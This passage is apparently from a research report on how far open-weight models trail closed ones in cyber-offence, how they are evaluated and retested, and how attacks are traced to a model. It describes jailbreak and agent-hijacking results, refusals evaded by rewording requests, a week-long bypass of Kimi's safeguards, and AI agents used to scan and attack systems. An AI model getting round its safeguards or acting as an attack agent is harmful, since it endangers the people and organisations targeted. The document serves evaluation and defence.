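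AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model in hacking when it came out. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that test. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

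The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

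These prices complicate the comparison, because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, whereas an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts may not help with a step that V4 Pro cannot do at all, but they could help with one it completes only some of the time.

Safeguards barely affected the results. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few more attempts.

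AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tailor its prompts or software to them, but it did not measure by how much. The next month, Z.ai reported that retraining had more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, so the underestimate can be slight only for people who do little or no training of their own.

The test network was also easier to attack than a well-defended real one, because nobody was defending it and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large advances that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

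### Kimi K3 and later tests

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together while it was available only as a hosted service. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The agencies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

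ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and awards credit for each stage of turning them into attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 earned all its credit from earlier stages and never reached the most serious one, running code of the attacker's choice. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

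On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Reaching step 17 takes less than half of the total effort, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten gives only a rough idea of reliability: at 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If it is 10%, someone who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

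1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders before one succeeded.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. AISI had said it would run its full comparison on the model once the weights were public, but its blog had listed no such retest by the end of October.

Most of the later tests looked at GLM-5.3 instead. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far on 17 September. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months on its own index of cyber tests.

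Anthropic's figures support the shorter estimate, at least for writing exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. AISI had been unsure whether open models would repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and one other model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about four months before GLM-5.3.

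Irregular used longer and more varied attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar assessment. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

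### CAISI's series on Chinese models

CAISI has regularly published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. The table includes the safeguard tests, which CAISI has run on only some of the models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Agent hijacking is prompt injection aimed at a model that uses tools such as email.

| Models and date of report | Capability | Safeguards and security |
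|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models; it was 12 times as likely to obey hijackers |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | A modest improvement on V3.1; 40.0% on the hacking test Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | No jailbreak or hijacking results |
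| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models across five subjects | No jailbreak or hijacking results |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, six months older, overall; similar to Opus 4.6, four months older, on cyber | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but no exploit-development tasks; more willing than US models to answer sensitive biology questions |

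The GLM-5.2 report shows how much refusals depend on wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which require similar skills but state no malicious purpose. This is consistent with SaferAI's result. The model also resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, but automated attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the US models.

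CAISI ran the published weights on its own servers and did not test copies modified to remove refusals. It therefore treats its safeguard results as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse the model, because they cover only misuse through prompts.

CAISI is not neutral in the competition between American and Chinese developers. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary as saying the evaluation shows that "American AI dominates". But CAISI publishes its settings and has reported results that favour Chinese models. In 2025 it found that a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, however, it had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive US alternative on five of seven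 benchmarks.

CAISI also tested gpt-oss, a US open-weight model, for comparison. It scored 49.5% on Cybench, ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking and all three DeepSeek models. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, it scored 42.2%, behind Kimi K2 Thinking at 50.5%.

### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score using a method that exam designers developed to compare pupils who have answered different questions. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If a model's ability is *θ* and a task's difficulty is *δ*, the chance of success is

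*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities into points. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10^(*d*/400), so a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten.

Suppose one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, which gives odds of 1. A model 200 points below it has odds of

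10^(−200/400) ≈ 0.316,

and a chance of success of

0.316 / (1 + 0.316) ≈ 0.24.

V4 Pro scored 800 points and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so V4 Pro would solve about 24% of the tasks that Opus 4.6 solves half the time. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so V4 Pro would solve only about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

A large gap on CAISI's scale can make little difference to someone with an easy task, even though it matters a lot for the hardest attacks. If the stronger model solves 95% of the easy tasks, a model 200 points lower still solves about 86%.

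The method can estimate missing results. CAISI ran only part of one hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and used the scale to estimate that the model would score 32% on the full benchmark. But estimates from little data are less certain, such as Kimi K3's position on the scale, which is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

The method also assumes that a more capable model has a better chance at every task. AISI's study of computing budgets found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks, so a single score can miss a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. CAISI also recalculates the scale with a somewhat different set of benchmarks for each report, so it is risky to subtract one report's score from another's.

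### Why estimates of the lag differ

Evaluators estimate how many months an open model lags behind closed ones by finding older closed models that performed about as well and comparing release dates. The estimate depends on which tests they use.

| Model | Evaluator | What the figure covers | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose to report | About 2 months |
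| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects, including cyber | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks; The Last Ones | 4 months; almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber; all subjects | 4 months; 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

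CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, whereas AISI tested only cyber. CAISI also used two benchmarks that developers could not easily have trained on. One was a partly private set of reasoning puzzles, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The other was a private software test, on which the models scored 44% and 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public science test, V4 Pro was only six points behind.

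Results for GLM-5.2 provide some evidence that the measured lag depends on which subjects are tested. CAISI found a lag of four months on cyber and six months overall. The cyber figure matches AISI's for short tasks.

The two agencies' results for V4 Pro may also be closer than they appear. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reads AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5. AISI matched V4 Pro to Opus 4.5, the nearer and newer model, which gave a lag of five months. Matching it to GPT-5 would have given eight.

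Two other testers, the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, reported that GLM-5.2 was level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Those tasks differ from carrying out a long attack, where AISI found GLM-5.2 weakest.

Defenders estimating when today's best closed capabilities might become freely available should therefore use a figure for the relevant kind of attack. The shortest credible estimate is safer for planning, because AISI thinks its tests understated what the open models could do.

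### When to retest

A fixed timetable would waste effort on models that few people use and could miss a sudden advance. Changes in what people can do with the weights are better reasons to retest:

- **A new method works on a similar model.** If new software or a new way of training raises one model's score by more than the test's margin of error, testers should try it on other widely used models.
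- **Computing becomes much cheaper.** A tenfold fall in price puts budgets that once seemed unrealistic within an attacker's reach.
- **Someone gets much more from the same base model.** GLM-5.3's gains were a reason to doubt earlier estimates of what GLM-5.2's weights could become.
- **The weights become public after a test of a hosted service.** Testers can then run everything that the service prevented, as AISI planned to do with Kimi K3.
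- **The earlier result proves unreliable.** Memorised answers, cheating and faulty questions all justify another test.
- **Investigators link the model to a serious attack.** They may have found an ability that the tests missed.

A model just below a danger threshold needs a retest after even a small improvement in methods, while one far below it needs a retest only after a larger one. Retesting becomes less useful once a stronger open model is just as cheap and easy to run, so a small model that works on a laptop can remain worth testing for longer.

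Computing costs need not prevent a quick check. At AISI's prices, ten attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with V4 Pro. Paying staff to build such a network and read the results for signs of cheating would cost far more.

### What makes two results comparable

Someone who retests a model needs to know exactly how the first test worked. Otherwise a higher score could come from a better method, an easier test or a different version of the model.

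| What to record | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact weights and their precision | CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to use that version in its own service |
| Where the model ran | A hosted service can add filters or limit which tests are possible |
| Prompt | GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without Z.ai's prompt |
| Tools and surrounding software | CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software |
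| Tokens, time and number of attempts | GLM-5.2 solved 29 tasks with one budget and 39 with another |
| Which safeguards were active | CAISI turned off the outer safeguards of closed US models when measuring capability, but left them on when testing safeguards |
| Scoring rule | On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's tests but produced complete exploits in only 12% of Anthropic's attempts |
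| Checks for memorised answers and cheating | GLM-5.3 used remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined |

Even the same organisation can get different results for the same model. CAISI's report of 8 July scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and its joint assessment with AISI two weeks later scores it at 24%. Neither explains the difference, though chance may account for some of it. Whatever the cause, evaluators who found a gain of two or three points on a retest could not be sure that a new method had produced it.

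The safest approach is to run both the old test and the new one on the same weights. If the old method gives the old score again and the new method gives a higher one, the change in method probably caused the increase. CAISI did a similar check on GLM-5.2, reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores before relying on its own setup.

Testers should also apply the new method to the models used for comparison. If the method helps open and closed models equally, the lag between them stays the same even though both have become more dangerous. Closed models are harder to retest because their developers may have withdrawn them. OpenAI's prediction that a maliciously retrained gpt-oss would stay below its High threshold relied on a comparison with o3, and outsiders can repeat that comparison only while OpenAI lets them use o3.

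None of the evaluations above repeats OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss with newer methods. CAISI tested only the published weights. Without OpenAI's altered weights, anyone who wanted to check the prediction would have to redo most of the fine-tuning.

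## Detecting harm and linking it to a model

Tests show what people could do with released weights, but investigators need evidence from victims, offenders' computers and companies that run models as a service to find out what people have done with them. Attribution means establishing which model, and which copy of it, someone used in an incident, for example whether an attack involved gpt-oss, an uncensored derivative of Qwen or a closed model.

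### Five steps from harm to a model

Someone first has to notice the harm, and someone has to investigate it. The investigator then has to establish that the person responsible used AI, identify the model, and find out which copy it was and whose computers ran it.

| Step | Traces that help | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Complaints, security alerts, stolen data, illegal images online | A company may never discover a break-in, and a person may never see a fake image of themselves |
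| Investigating | Server logs, malware samples, seized computers | The victim may repair the damage without calling anyone in |
| Establishing that AI was used | Prompts left in malware, code rewritten within seconds, session logs | A person could have written the same code or email |
| Identifying the model | Configuration files, source code, network traffic | The trace may name only the software around the model |
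| Identifying the copy and its host | The address that received the prompts, model files on a seized computer | A private copy may leave no trace outside its owner's machine |

Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose that 1,000 attacks all involved AI, victims noticed 800 of them, and investigators looked into 400. If the investigators proved the use of AI in 160 cases and identified the model in 80, they might trace the specific copy in only 24. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

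Careless attackers make the third step easier. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that many early AI-assisted attackers left servers exposed, hid their activity poorly or forgot to remove prompts from their malware. In a ransomware attack called JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig uncovered, an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. An analyst at another company, Expel, said the ransom's bitcoin address may have been hallucinated. Speed and mistakes like these suggest that attackers used AI, but they do little to identify the model because many models could produce them. Attackers also make fewer mistakes as they gain experience, so the known cases probably overrepresent beginners.

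The fourth step can go wrong even when an investigator has the criminal product. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined AI services that criminals advertised in 2023 under names such as WolfGPT and DarkGPT, and reported on the models behind seven of them. Two came with source code, which showed that they called OpenAI models. Network traffic showed that a third used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and a hosting page showed the same for a fourth.

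For the other three services, the researchers found only indirect evidence of the underlying model. DarkGPT's chat window mentioned an OpenAI model, EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name of another, and FreedomGPT's documentation led to an uncensored derivative of Llama 2. The four confirmed services all ran on closed models, although their names suggested custom-built criminal ones. The researchers also paid for three services, including WormGPT, and never received access. An advertisement for a criminal AI service is weak evidence about the model behind it, and there may be no service at all.

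Public web applications are easier to trace. In the later study that traced 52 applications to uncensored open-weight models, Lin and colleagues began with 188 applications listed in AI directories, identified 543 underlying models and confirmed 173 of them as uncensored. This tracing shows which models the applications run on, but it starts from a product instead of a victim, as does 10a Labs' count of malicious projects on GitHub.

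### Synthetic sexual imagery

The link between open-weight models and harm is best documented for sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Much of the evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. In 2023, it found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts selected the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of them broke UK law. The IWF also identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

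More searching is unlikely to explain an increase that large. The totals still depend on where analysts look and on whether they can recognise synthetic material. As the videos become more realistic, analysts may mistake some of them for recordings of real abuse, which would make the count too low.

These images are easier to investigate than most cybercrime. Trained analysts search for them, so detection doesn't depend on a victim coming forward, and the image is evidence of the harm and usually of the use of AI. Identifying the model is harder, because the evidence may point to a type of model but seldom to a particular one. The IWF learned about offenders' tools partly from their forum discussions, and warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline. In 2025 its analysts thought many of the videos came from freely available models that offenders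 had fine-tuned.

Some popular programs for running Stable Diffusion write the prompt, the settings and a short identifier for the model into each image file they save. An investigator who seizes the original files could match that identifier to a published model. But many websites remove this information from uploaded images, and an offender can delete it.

Open-weight models are not the only source of AI-generated criminal images. In January 2026 the IWF reported such images of girls on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok, xAI's closed model. However, offenders may be mistaken or lying about which tool they used.

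In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used descriptions and other metadata to search for models made to depict particular people on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site where people share image models. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, which together had nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of these models, 96% targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

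Most people can make such a model with a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that a user loads alongside them. Training can take as few as 20 pictures of the target and 15 minutes on a good consumer graphics card. The models in the study were built on Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image models that also appear in Casper and colleagues' survey of safety documentation.

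The models are known in this case, but download counts do not show how many images people made with them. The models averaged about 430 downloads each, though a few were probably far more popular. Many of their pages indicated that they were meant for sexual images, but some people may have wanted ordinary portraits of celebrities.

Casper and colleagues cite both this study and the IWF's work for their statement about child abuse material. The IWF's evidence is more direct, because Hawkins and colleagues studied models of identifiable people in general and did not compare the tools that child abusers use. The two sources complement each other because the IWF found the images but could usually name only the type of model, and Hawkins and colleagues found the models without the images. The method also depends on open weights, since most closed image services do not let a customer train the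 model on 20 photographs of a stranger and download the result.

### An operator whose agent gave him away

A cyberattack that uses an open-weight model may not depend on the weights being open. It does if the attacker runs the model privately, retrains it or rents it from a host other than its developer. If the attacker instead sends prompts to the developer's own service, the developer can see the prompts and close the account, much as with a closed model.

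Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a case in July 2026 that illustrates the difference. A Chinese-speaking operator connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands on a computer. The operator controlled the agent through the messaging app Telegram.

Unit 42 recovered the log of one session, from 7 May. DeepSeek first targeted a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, found 84 Langflow installations through a search engine for internet-connected systems, and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed settings that the target did not have.

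DeepSeek then looked for a better target. It compared how widely ten families of products were used, searched for popular new attack code and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. Of the 25,209 exposed n8n systems in China, the model sampled about 100, probed around 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that worked without a login, but the forms the model found required one. The log ends after it scanned more than 50 further systems without finding a way in.

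The confirmed damage came from attacks the operator carried out by hand. The operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a programming tool. The operator had also deleted a list of other targets, so the full damage may be greater than Unit 42 could confirm. The agent never completed an attack, so Unit 42 goes too far in describing its work as proof of a functional, end-to-end autonomous capability. According to the log, it did choose targets, give up on a bad idea and try another without help.

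Investigators know nearly all of this because of one mistake by the agent. When it was asked through Telegram to share files, it started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. That exposed the configuration files, access keys, target lists, command history and session logs. The operator had been more careful, emptying folders of attack code after use and turning off the storage of responses in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

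The configuration files show that Hermes Agent sent its prompts to DeepSeek's own service, and that the operator's setup for Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax used a service run by Alibaba. Requests to Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code went through an intermediary that made them harder to trace. None of the tools that Unit 42 lists used a model on the operator's own hardware. DeepSeek was therefore able, in principle, to notice and stop the activity, and the attack did not require public weights.

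Open weights may still have given the operator a fallback. If DeepSeek had closed the account, the operator could have used the same model through another hosting company or run it on a rented server. If OpenAI bans a customer, they can't do either with its closed models, although they can try to open another account.

Unit 42 thinks the operator probably chose DeepSeek because Western companies' controls got in the way. OpenAI supported part of this account by confirming that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The evidence about Anthropic is much weaker, because none of the ten recovered Claude Code entries shows Claude refusing an attack. They contain only connection tests, checks of which model was in use and one request to install software.

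The operator may also have had other reasons to choose DeepSeek. They already used it in a separate project to sort vulnerability news, and someone in China might prefer a cheap domestic service that works without an intermediary. The refusals by OpenAI's service are well established, but their influence on this choice is a reasonable guess.

### State-linked groups and unnamed open models

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, has reported that groups linked to the Chinese government used Chinese AI models for hacking. Its evidence is scripts and logs that it obtained in recent months, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write attack code. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model that the researchers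 thought was probably DeepSeek to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The groups used several open models, and the firm could not always identify which one, so the increase is little evidence of how much DeepSeek contributed. The timing alone also doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. The groups might have received more staff or new orders in the same period, and TeamT5 may have become better at detecting their attacks.

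It is unclear from NDTV's account whether the groups ran DeepSeek themselves. The researchers attribute its popularity to good performance, weak safeguards, low running costs and ease of customisation. Customisation suggests that the groups ran private copies, but the word can also mean writing instructions for a hosted model. The researchers had recorded no incidents involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for hackers to run. That explanation is consistent with hackers hosting models themselves, but a high price per token could also deter them from using a hosted service.

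The same investigators found Chinese attackers using closed models too. A group called Slime22 posed as an engineer testing security to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. Another security firm, CyCraft, found that a seller of hacking software had consulted ChatGPT about decrypting messages from a think-tank employee's computer. CyCraft learned this from thousands of the seller's screenshots on a public shared drive, so investigators again depended on an attacker's carelessness.

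Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view but gives less detail. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) warned of a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs that coordinate AI agents to look for weaknesses and break in, and security testers originally used them for defence. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed their low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to models that other companies host, which can include closed models. The NCSC did not name any models or estimate how many attackers used each route.

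It did name the frameworks. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The frameworks try many things quickly and leave a trail in the victim's logs, so defenders can often recognise that an agent attacked them. But the victim sees only the commands that reach its systems, not the exchange between the framework and the model, which takes place elsewhere. Defenders who identify the framework may therefore learn nothing about which model it used.

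Counting installations of the frameworks has the same limitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch had tracked 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running these frameworks. Those figures show how widely the frameworks are installed, but they do not separate criminals from legitimate testers or show which models either group used.

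The NCSC's annual review contains a claim that depends more clearly on open weights. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the review describes Russian cyber actors adapting and retraining open models to suit their intelligence needs instead of developing their own from scratch. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning, but an intelligence service would be reluctant to give its training data to a foreign company, so private copies of open models are much more likely. But ITPro names neither the models nor any attack in which the Russians used them.

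| Case | Evidence that AI was used | Model | How attackers reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's operator | A session log and configuration files | DeepSeek for the autonomous attempts | DeepSeek's own service |
| TeamT5's state-linked groups | Scripts and logs | Often DeepSeek, sometimes uncertain | Not reported |
| NCSC warning, November 2026 | Incidents in several sectors | None named | Open models or resold access, proportions unknown |
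| Russian actors in the NCSC's review | The agency's own observation, details not public | Open models, none named | Probably private copies, since they retrained them |

The case with the best evidence therefore did not depend on open weights, and the case that probably did has the least public evidence. This is roughly what one would expect, because someone who uses a hosted service leaves the service's address in their files and a record with the provider, while someone with a private copy may leave neither.

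### Biology and the missing record

In biology, investigators would want to detect dangerous activity long before anyone was harmed. A closed provider has some chance of doing so. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned the Claude users whose activity could have supported biological weapons development and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. All five steps can happen within one company, because the suspicious prompts are evidence that AI was used and the company already knows which model answered them.

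If the same person had asked a downloaded model, no company would have seen the conversation. The first sign might have been a suspicious order for DNA, a tip from an acquaintance or an unrelated police search. Police who seized the computer could find the model and perhaps some saved conversations. Without searching the computer, investigators might never learn that AI was involved, even if their investigation of the biological material succeeded.

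Outside tests cannot fill this gap. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced a plan for a bioweapon attack and recipes for chemical weapons. CBS News notes that such activity could happen without Moonshot's knowledge because the model is open-weight. The test shows that people can get Kimi to produce such answers, but not that anyone has used it to prepare an attack or that the answers would work.

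The lack of public cases involving downloaded models is therefore weak evidence about how many people have tried. If each attempt has a probability *q* of becoming public with the model named, the chance of hearing about none of *N* independent attempts is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If *q* is 2% and there have been 30 attempts, the chance of hearing about none of them is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. It would take about 150 attempts for that chance to fall below 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result. A large outbreak would be much harder to miss, so an empty public record is stronger evidence against successful mass attacks than against failed or unfinished ones.

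### What closed providers' reports can stand in for

Because closed providers see much more of how people use their models, researchers sometimes have to rely on their reports to judge how people misuse AI in general. The most detailed example concerns a Chinese state-backed campaign in September 2025 that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Logan Graham of Anthropic later described the campaign in testimony. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the human operators intervened only four to six times, and Graham estimated that the model automated 80–90% of the work.

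Outsiders could not have produced those figures from a victim's logs, because estimating a model's share of the work requires a record of what the humans asked and what the model did in response. Unit 42 found the operator's whole workspace but recovered only one autonomous session and no human instruction beyond the first.

Some of this information also applies to open-weight models. A report can show which parts of an attack people delegate to the model and how they disguise their requests. It can also show how an AI-driven attack looks to the victim, which helps defenders regardless of which model the next attacker uses. If a tactic works with Claude, an open model of similar ability can probably support it too, and evaluators can build a test to check.

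The reports are much less useful for estimating how often people misuse open-weight models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. It concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

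The bias could also run the other way. The strongest closed models are better at long attacks, so some capable groups accept the risk of detection to use them, as the group behind the 2025 campaign did. Unskilled people may use a familiar chatbot because they don't know how to run anything else. The users of closed and open models differ in several ways, so no simple multiplier converts one total into the other.

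Closed providers also choose which cases to publish. They compete with open-weight developers and can use a report to advertise their vigilance. They usually cannot see what happened after a user copied an answer elsewhere, so they may count a request as misuse even if it led to nothing. Their records may be most useful for confirming other people's findings. In Unit 42's case, OpenAI supplied evidence about refusals that was missing from the operator's own files.

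Hosted open-weight models could yield the same kind of evidence. DeepSeek and Alibaba receive the prompts customers send to their services, so they could investigate abuse and publish their findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Unit 42 mentions no confirmation from either company. Only private copies are a complete blind spot. What outsiders can learn about abuse of hosted copies depends on what the hosts look for and choose to disclose.

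### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect public reports of harm from AI so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, records the alleged developer, deployer and victims of each incident. These categories are easy to fill in for a company's faulty chatbot, but harder for an attack that used a privately run, modified model. In that case the deployer is an unidentified criminal, and "developer" could mean the company that trained the original model, the hobbyist who removed its refusals or the person who compressed it.

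The OECD's AI incidents monitor works from news coverage and uses AI to write its summaries. The OECD says the entries do not represent its official views. Two entries cover cases described above, so readers can compare those entries with the original evidence.

OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes Unit 42's case. It attributes the data theft to the AI-driven attacks, but Unit 42 found that the operator stole the data manually. It also reports that Western AI platforms refused to help, although only OpenAI's refusals were confirmed. A reader who relied on the entry would conclude that DeepSeek had autonomously broken into organisations and stolen their data.

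OECD's entry on TeamT5's research, *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), makes a similar change by attributing the doubling of attacks to DeepSeek. TeamT5 had described a mixture of models that it could not always identify. The entry's text later mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT, but its title names only DeepSeek. A researcher who counted models by title would record one open-weight model and miss two closed products.

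Both entries attribute more to DeepSeek than the investigators did. This shows that a database can overstate what a named model did, though two entries are too few to show how often this happens. It is also unclear from either summary whether the attackers used a private copy or DeepSeek's service. A count of "incidents involving open-weight models" based on such entries would mix attacks that needed open weights with attacks that did not.

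The entries also differ greatly in size. One covers a single operator whose autonomous attacks failed, and the other covers a large increase in activity by several state-affiliated groups. Each counts as one entry, so the total measures how many stories journalists and database editors treated as separate, which may have little to do with the number of victims or the amount of damage.

Unequal detection distorts comparisons further. Suppose a database captures half of the serious incidents involving closed models, because providers report them, but only one in 20 of those involving private copies. Ten recorded incidents with closed models would then represent 20 real ones, while five with private copies would represent 100. The database would show twice as many incidents for closed models, when private copies actually had five times as many. Collecting more incidents at the same detection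 rates would not correct this error.

Publicity can inflate the count for well-known models, even though most private use remains invisible. A story about Chinese hackers using DeepSeek attracts more attention than one about hackers using an obscure derivative, and journalists may use the original model's name for any model derived from it.

Better monitoring of AI systems in use could reduce some of these distortions. NIST AI 800-4, a report published in March 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, addresses how to monitor deployed systems, but it is no substitute for a count of harm. Monitoring also requires an operator willing to keep records. A company running a customer-service assistant on a fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss can log its conversations, the exact version of the weights and any changes to the system prompt. If the assistant caused harm, those records would identify the model and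 the copy at once, but a criminal running the same copy at home would have every reason not to keep them.

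## Reporting flaws and incidents, and what can be done about them

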